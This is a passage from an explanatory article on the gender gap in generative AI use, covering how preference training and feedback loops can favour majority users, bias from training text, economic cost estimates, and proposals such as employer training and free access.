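If an AI system averages its users' preferences, women who make up 45% of users get a compromise only slightly nearer to men's preference, while at 10% they get almost nothing of what they want. If the system follows the majority, women are no better off at 45% than at 10%, but they get everything they want once they pass half.

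Preference training can behave like either rule. A common kind of reward model gives two answers scores that differ by the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. If 55% of the feedback favors the men's answer, the difference is ln(55/45), or about 0.20. Training then pushes the model toward the higher score, while a penalty of strength β keeps it close to where it started. A model that at first gave both answers equally often will end up giving the men's answer with probability

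p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.20/β))

With β = 1 this is 55%, the same as men's share of the feedback. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1 it is 88%, so the model usually gives the response that a small majority prefers.

The effect is much smaller if men's and women's preferences overlap, as they do in the studies above. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women prefer the first answer. If women supply 45% of the feedback, 51% of all feedback favors that answer, and even the weak penalty gives p = 60%. If women supply 10%, as on Product Hunt, 58% of feedback favors it, and the same penalty gives p = 96%.

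Research on preference training confirms that larger groups have more influence. According to *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), the standard method gives more weight to preferences that appear more often in the data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) also finds that a single reward model favors dominant groups, and proposes a method that learns what the groups have in common, which improved win rate by up to 20% over an earlier fairness method. The way ratings were combined also mattered in Ali and colleagues' experiments. Averaging them reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating (0.242), but a majority vote reduced it by only 0.158.

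### When a small gap grows

So far the user base has stayed fixed. For a cycle, women also have to respond to worse answers by using AI less. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, worked out when this makes a gap grow. In their model, a developer keeps retraining a system to minimize the average error for whoever is using it at the time. The number of users in group k changes from one round to the next as

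λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) · ν(Rₖ) + bₖ

where λₖ is the number of users, Rₖ the error they experience, ν the share who stay (which falls as the error rises) and bₖ the number of newcomers.

In one of their examples, half the users want the answer −1 and half want +1, and the error is the squared distance from what a person wants. The system settles on 0, which is equally bad for both groups. If one group happens to become slightly larger, the average moves toward it, so more of its members stay and more of the others leave. Close to the even split, their condition works out to a simple rule, in which each round multiplies the gap between the groups by

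s + 2d

where s is the share of users who stay at the even split and d is how much that share drops per unit of extra error. The gap grows if the result is above 1. Hashimoto and colleagues use ν(x) = e^(−x), which makes s and d both about 0.37, so the gap grows by about 10% per round. If users were half as sensitive to errors, the factor would be 0.74 and the gap would disappear. If 90% of users stayed each round, though, d would only need to exceed 0.05, because a gap between loyal groups fades slowly.

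If the error is the absolute distance, the system switches entirely to the larger group's answer as soon as one group is larger, as under the toy example's majority rule. The even split is then unstable no matter how users react.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested the idea on an autocomplete tool, but simulated the cycle. They gave crowdworkers tweets to type in either African-American English or standard American English. They asked 1,000 of them how satisfied they were and whether they would keep using the tool, then used the answers to calculate how the groups would change over time.

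It is unclear how large d is for chatbots. In the Meta study, new users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the answers they got on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. That suggests a weak response, but it is only a correlation, and hearts are a narrow measure of quality. The likely reasons for women's lower use, such as unfamiliarity and worries about cheating, also have little to do with bad answers. If those are the main reasons, improving the answers for women won't persuade many more of them to use chatbots, and making the answers worse might not cause many to stop.

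Women's share of ChatGPT's users rose from a minority to more than half. This is evidence against a strong cycle, which should have pushed their share down. A weaker cycle could still exist, since enough new women could have joined to outnumber those who left, and the share might have risen even faster without it. The cycle would also start to favor women if they came to supply more than half of ChatGPT's feedback. Koning's worry fits products like Claude better, because American men are still about twice as likely as women to use Claude.

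### Bias from the source text

AI systems can also be biased against women for reasons that have nothing to do with who uses them. The best recent evidence is *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Srinivasa Desikan, 2025), a Nature study of nearly 1.4 million online images and videos and nine language models. Women appeared younger than men across occupations and social roles, even though US census data show no systematic age difference between men and women at work. Delecourt also co-wrote the AI working paper with Koning.

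One of the nine models was GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI released in 2019, three years before ChatGPT. The more strongly it linked a social role with men, the more strongly it tended to link that role with older age (a correlation of 0.87). No chatbot users had rated its answers, so their preferences can't have caused the bias. The bias must have come from the training text or from how OpenAI selected and used that text.

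The researchers also had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names. On average, it made the women 1.6 years younger than the men and gave them almost a year less experience. When it scored the résumés, it rated older men highest, although young women scored higher than young men. These differences are modest, and ChatGPT had already been through preference training, so the résumés alone aren't enough to tell whether the bias came from the text it was trained on or from feedback.

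Unequal participation may also bias the text that models are trained on. Guilbeault and colleagues note that Reddit's users and Wikipedia's editors are mostly men, and that developers often train models on text from both sites. They suggest that training on text from a more equal mix of contributors might reduce the bias, but they did not test this. If they are right, unequal participation does bias AI systems, as Koning argues, but it does so through who writes the training text, and getting more women to use chatbots would do little to fix that.

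Developers' choices also matter. According to Stanford University (2025), the researchers who conducted the Nature study criticize companies for relying too much on simple filters to remove bias. Seo and Chung argue that men make most of the decisions about which tasks to automate and how. The "self-reinforcing vicious cycle" they describe starts with bias in the existing data, while Koning's starts with women's low use.

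A model can reproduce stereotypes about women and still be just as useful to them, and two studies found little sign of worse service. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) compared answers to the same questions asked about men and about women. On average, the answers differed little in how much information they contained, but the share of questions with a significant difference ranged from about 1% to 38%, depending on the topic and the model. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions with help from a model that also showed its confidence level. Women's accuracy rose by 9.1 percentage points and men's by 6.0, nearly closing the gap between them. Both studies tested models at a single point in time, so detecting a gradual drift toward men's preferences would require repeating such tests on successive versions.

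## Would unequal use widen economic inequality, and what does Koning propose?

Even if AI systems are unbiased, Koning expects that men will gain more from generative AI because they use it more, and that society will lose some of what women would have made with it. Stephany and Duszynski (2026) suggest in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* that men's advantage could grow, because those who use AI earlier or more heavily may learn skills sooner and become more visible at work.

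Whether unequal use widens inequality depends on how much people gain from using AI and whether those gains raise their pay. So far, researchers have found large gains in some settings, losses in others, and almost no effect on pay.

### What the gap might cost

Otis and colleagues put a price on the gap in their 2024 paper. Smiley, in *Leaning In is not the answer for women not using generative AI*, quotes them as writing that "a persistent 25% usage gap" could cost the United States "hundreds-of-billions of dollars" in productivity and growth. Jackson reports the same estimate. The quoted sentence has no calculation and no time frame, but a rough version needs only a few numbers:

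annual loss = W × (m − w) × g

W is the yearly value of women's work, m and w are the shares of men and women who use AI, and g is how much more a person produces by using it. Suppose W is $6 trillion, roughly what US employers pay women in wages and benefits. If half of men use AI and women are 25% less likely to use it, then 37.5% of women use it, which is 12.5 percentage points below the share of men.

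| Gain in output per user | Annual loss, 12.5-point gap | Annual loss, 3-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | $21 billion | $5 billion |
| 15% | $113 billion | $27 billion |
| 26% | $195 billion | $47 billion |

The smallest gain comes from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* that chatbot users saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours. The other two gains come from earlier studies the paper cites, one of customer and IT support agents (15%) and one of software developers (26%).

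The loss therefore approaches hundreds of billions a year only if women who don't use AI would gain as much from it, across all their work, as the developers did. At the Danish rate, the loss would take about ten years to pass $200 billion. Even that estimate may be too high, because people who stand to gain most from a tool tend to adopt it first, so women who haven't adopted AI may gain less from it than current users do.

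The estimate also depends on the gap persisting. The last column uses the three-point gap that Pew found among American adults in February 2026, and all its losses are below $50 billion. The column understates the losses in one respect, because it ignores that women use the tools less often.

### Does using AI pay off?

Koning's own research gives reason to doubt that everyone who uses AI benefits. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues ran a five-month experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, probably the same ones whose use of a WhatsApp mentor they later compared by gender. They randomly chose who got access to a GPT-4 business assistant, then tracked revenues and profits.

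On average, they found no statistically significant effect, but the assistant seems to have helped some owners and hurt others. *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the version published in *Management Science*, reports that the assistant made owners whose businesses were doing badly at the start perform nearly 10% worse, while those who were doing well may have gained over 15%. The effects on the two groups differed by more than 0.20 standard deviations. In an earlier working paper, Otis, Clarke and colleagues estimated the loss at about 8%.

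The difference in results seems to come from which advice each group chose to follow, since the struggling owners did not appear to ask worse questions or get worse advice. The assistant could offer good and bad ideas in the same conversation, and an owner who follows a bad one may be worse off than with no assistant.

The result means that equal adoption would not automatically close an income gap. If women's businesses were earning less to begin with, equal use of that assistant could have left them further behind. But the experimenters divided the owners by past performance, not gender, so the result doesn't show that women gain less than men.

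In contrast, a newer experiment, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found that AI closed about three quarters of the performance gap between more and less educated participants, from 0.548 standard deviations to 0.139. The more educated participants still used AI somewhat more effectively. The tasks may explain the contrast with Kenya, since running a business involves making open-ended decisions and carrying them out. The technology has also improved a lot since GPT-4. If AI now mostly helps people who start behind, women who avoid it have more to lose than the Kenyan results suggest.

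Research output is closer to the inventions and ideas that Koning fears losing. In a 2025 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Tang and colleagues found that male researchers' publication output rose 6.4% more than women's after ChatGPT arrived. They linked the difference to men's higher use, according to *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*.

The direction of the difference fits Koning's argument, but unequal adoption alone is unlikely to produce one that large. If 15 percentage points more men than women used AI and every user gained equally, each user's output would have had to rise by about 43% to create a 6.4% difference between all men and all women. Men may also have used the tools more heavily or benefited more from them, or something unrelated to AI may have changed around the same time. Publication counts also don't measure the quality of the additional papers.

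The best evidence on pay is from Denmark. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including teaching, law and software development. The researchers linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours, then compared how these changed after ChatGPT's release for workers who did and didn't take up chatbots.

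Humlum and Vestergaard find no effect on earnings or hours in the latest version of their paper, retitled *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, and can rule out effects larger than 2% two years after ChatGPT's launch. In an updated abstract of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they add that this holds even for intensive users, early adopters and workers who reported large gains.

These results imply that unequal use could have had only a small effect on pay differences in Denmark. In 2024, women there were about 12 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work. If using it raised pay by at most 2% for both women and men, the difference in use could have widened the gender pay gap by at most about a quarter of a percentage point.

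One reason is that the time savings were small. Another is that, as Humlum and Vestergaard estimated in the May 2025 version, only 3–7% of workers' productivity gains turned into higher earnings. A self-employed Kenyan keeps her own profits, so unequal gains could affect her income much sooner than a Danish office worker's.

The Danish result may not last. People who adopted chatbots tended to move into better-paid occupations where the tools are more useful, though too few have done so to change average earnings. If these moves become common and men make more of them than women, the pay gap could widen.

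### Free tools and workplaces without judgment

Koning's proposals are mostly for employers. In 2024, he and his co-authors also called for more research into why women use AI less. Delecourt told Charter that the three causes she speculated about would have "very different policy implications".

In *Gender inequalities*, the French business school IÉSEG's account of a March 2026 webinar, Koning praises a coding platform that waived its charges for International Women's Day, but adds that making such a tool free would not guarantee that more women used it. Evidence from Kenya supports his point, since women there were less likely than men to take up ChatGPT even when researchers offered it to them.

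Smiley questions those offers because 73.9% of the people who responded to the Facebook ads were men. She wonders whether the ads appealed mainly to male interests. That could explain why few women responded, but not why the women who did respond used ChatGPT less.

Delecourt still thinks free access is worth testing. She suggested that a company first check whether it has a gender gap and whether the gap is associated with differences in productivity. It could then run an A/B test, comparing two approaches on different groups of employees. For example, it could provide the tools free or present them in a way that appeals more to women.

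Koning's other main proposal is to create workplaces where everyone feels free to take part and experiment with AI and "won't be judged" for it. Ruchika Malhotra quotes him in The Persistent's *Can We Please Stop Shaming Women On AI Once and for All?*, which objects to blaming women for the gap. She cites the influencer Mel Robbins, who urged women to upload bank statements to Microsoft's Copilot and, Malhotra writes, did not at first disclose her paid partnership with it. Malhotra agrees with Koning's remedy and notes that he and his co-authors make leaders responsible for it.

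Smiley accepts that the full paper treats the causes thoughtfully, but thinks a summary of it mostly tells women to try harder. She argues that if women avoid AI because the tools are unethical, companies should fix the tools, and if women avoid it because colleagues judge them harshly, the colleagues should change.

The second of these demands is close to what Koning proposes, but it is hard to carry out. Munis (2026), in *Women are avoiding the very technology that threatens them most*, cites research in which evaluators judged female engineers less competent than male engineers for identical AI-assisted work. A manager who promises not to judge people for using AI may still be unable to prevent such judgments. Until they change, a woman who follows the advice to use AI more could damage her reputation. Seo and Chung call women's position a double bind.

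The Danish data on encouragement are the closest thing to a test of Koning's proposal, although an employer who encourages AI may still judge women unfairly for using it. Where employers did not encourage chatbots, 47% of typical workers had used them for work, and women trailed comparable men by about 12 percentage points. Where employers did, 83% had used them and the gap was 5 points. But encouragement alone may have widened the gap in frequent use, which is where American women are furthest behind. Where employers prohibited chatbots, adoption fell to about a third of its usual level, but about 80% of the gender gap remained, which fits the Norwegian ban experiment.

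### Training and time to practice

Koning and his co-authors also recommend AI training for all employees, according to The Persistent. Delecourt suggests that managers could make learning the tools part of a week's assigned work, so that people with little free time don't have to do it at home. They could also set up groups in which colleagues try AI on their own jobs, or encourage people to bring a coworker to training. Asked whether training should be mandatory, Delecourt said it "could be one way" to even things out.

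The evidence for training is better than for any other remedy. Among Danish workers whose employers provided it, the gender gap was only 3.6 points, and training also narrowed the gap in daily use. In Germany, a survey of more than 4,800 people of working age by the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) and the nonprofit Initiative D21 found a gap of 16 points overall, but only one point in intensive use where employers paid for training, the researchers told IAB-Forum. The gap was not statistically significant where companies had actively introduced AI into their work, but men used AI even more where companies only provided devices and infrastructure.

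Neither study assigned training at random, so employers who train their staff may differ in other ways, such as by hiring women who already like technology. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for some of these differences. Firm characteristics such as age, size and productivity explained only 1.3% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation. Their results held when they accounted for workers' tasks, and were similar when they relied on coworkers' reports of what the employer did. This makes it more plausible that employers' measures themselves narrow the gap, but the A/B tests Delecourt suggests would be stronger evidence.

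Closing the gap in use would also not be enough to close a gap in income. Danish workers whose employers encouraged chatbots reported 10–40% greater benefits from them, such as time saved and better work, but even they did not earn measurably more. Training might still help women get hired. According to *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, Carvajal and colleagues found that AI skills improved women's job prospects more than men's.

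The Kenyan trial suggests that what the training covers matters too. The HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* concludes from it that companies should train people to tell good AI advice from bad and to test the advice before acting on it. Training that only persuades people to use a chatbot more often could leave some of them worse off.

Some women may also have good reasons to avoid AI. Mara Bolis, who founded the AI adoption lab First Prompt, argues in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that women's hesitancy is "risk awareness" rather than risk aversion. She cites AI's invented facts, biased answers and weak privacy. Stephany and Duszynski likewise conclude that women's perceptions of AI's social and ethical consequences drive the difference in use more than access or ability do. If they are right, a company that treats these objections as a lack of skill will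 misunderstand the women who raise them.

Bolis doesn't recommend abstaining, however. She compares opting out of AI to opting out of electricity, and thinks women who take part can push for better systems. Her organization runs AI workshops, so she has a stake in this conclusion. She favors small groups in which women learn from one another. She also goes further than Koning by calling for regulation. She supports the AI Civil Rights Act, a US bill that would require independent audits of AI systems and let people sue companies that break the rules.

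The German survey's findings partly counter the argument from caution. People who expected AI to take over monotonous tasks were 30 percentage points more likely to use it, and this was equally true of women and men. Fear of losing a job to automation was associated with higher use only among men. Telling women that they will fall behind may therefore be a poor way to persuade them. Showing them a specific task that AI does well seems more promising, and it leaves them free to decide that the benefit isn't worth the risk.

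### Who builds the tools

After the 2021 patent study, Koning wrote in The Conversation that increasing the number of women scientists would not be enough to fix biased products, because women scientists were 40% less likely than men to commercialize their research. He argued that helping them do so should lead to more women inventors and more female-focused inventions, at least in the short term, but he did not propose a particular program.

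He made a similar point about AI at the 2026 webinar. IÉSEG reports that he has found that AI startups are smaller than other startups, create more value per employee, and employ men more often. If careers now advance fastest at these firms, their hiring could widen inequality even if women and men used chatbots equally.

Koning also said that knowing more about who uses AI would help companies build tools that work for everyone. A developer that knew its users' gender could give women's feedback more weight when few women use its tool, which would address the bias he worries about even if women didn't use AI more. But he acknowledged that privacy rules make such data hard to collect. Collecting more personal data could also put off some of the women whose feedback a company wants, since privacy is one of the concerns Bolis lists.

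### Job loss

For many women, losing a job to AI may be a bigger danger than using it too little. Munis reports a Brookings analysis of the 6.1 million American workers whose jobs AI is most likely to disrupt and who are least able to adapt. Women make up 86% of this group, in roles such as receptionist and legal clerk. Learning to use ChatGPT may not protect a receptionist's job, even if it helps her do it better.

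In *Pre-AI Sorting, Post-AI Inequality*, Gardberg, Heyman and colleagues simulated this kind of effect for Sweden and found that generative AI could widen the gender wage gap simply because women more often hold the jobs it is likely to affect. The simulations apply predicted effects to 2021 jobs and wages, so the wider gap is a possible outcome. But researchers writing in ProMarket see signs of this effect in Swedish employers' data. They report that young women were more affected than young men, and that the clearest reason was that more of them worked in the jobs AI affects first.

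Equal use would leave this source of inequality in place. AI skills might help some women move to safer work, as Danish adopters moved to better-paid occupations. But Brookings found that women in highly exposed jobs were more likely to leave the workforce than to find new work. Women who lose their jobs also lose access to training through their employer. Bolis wants policies and programs for these workers, and those would have to come from outside the workplace.
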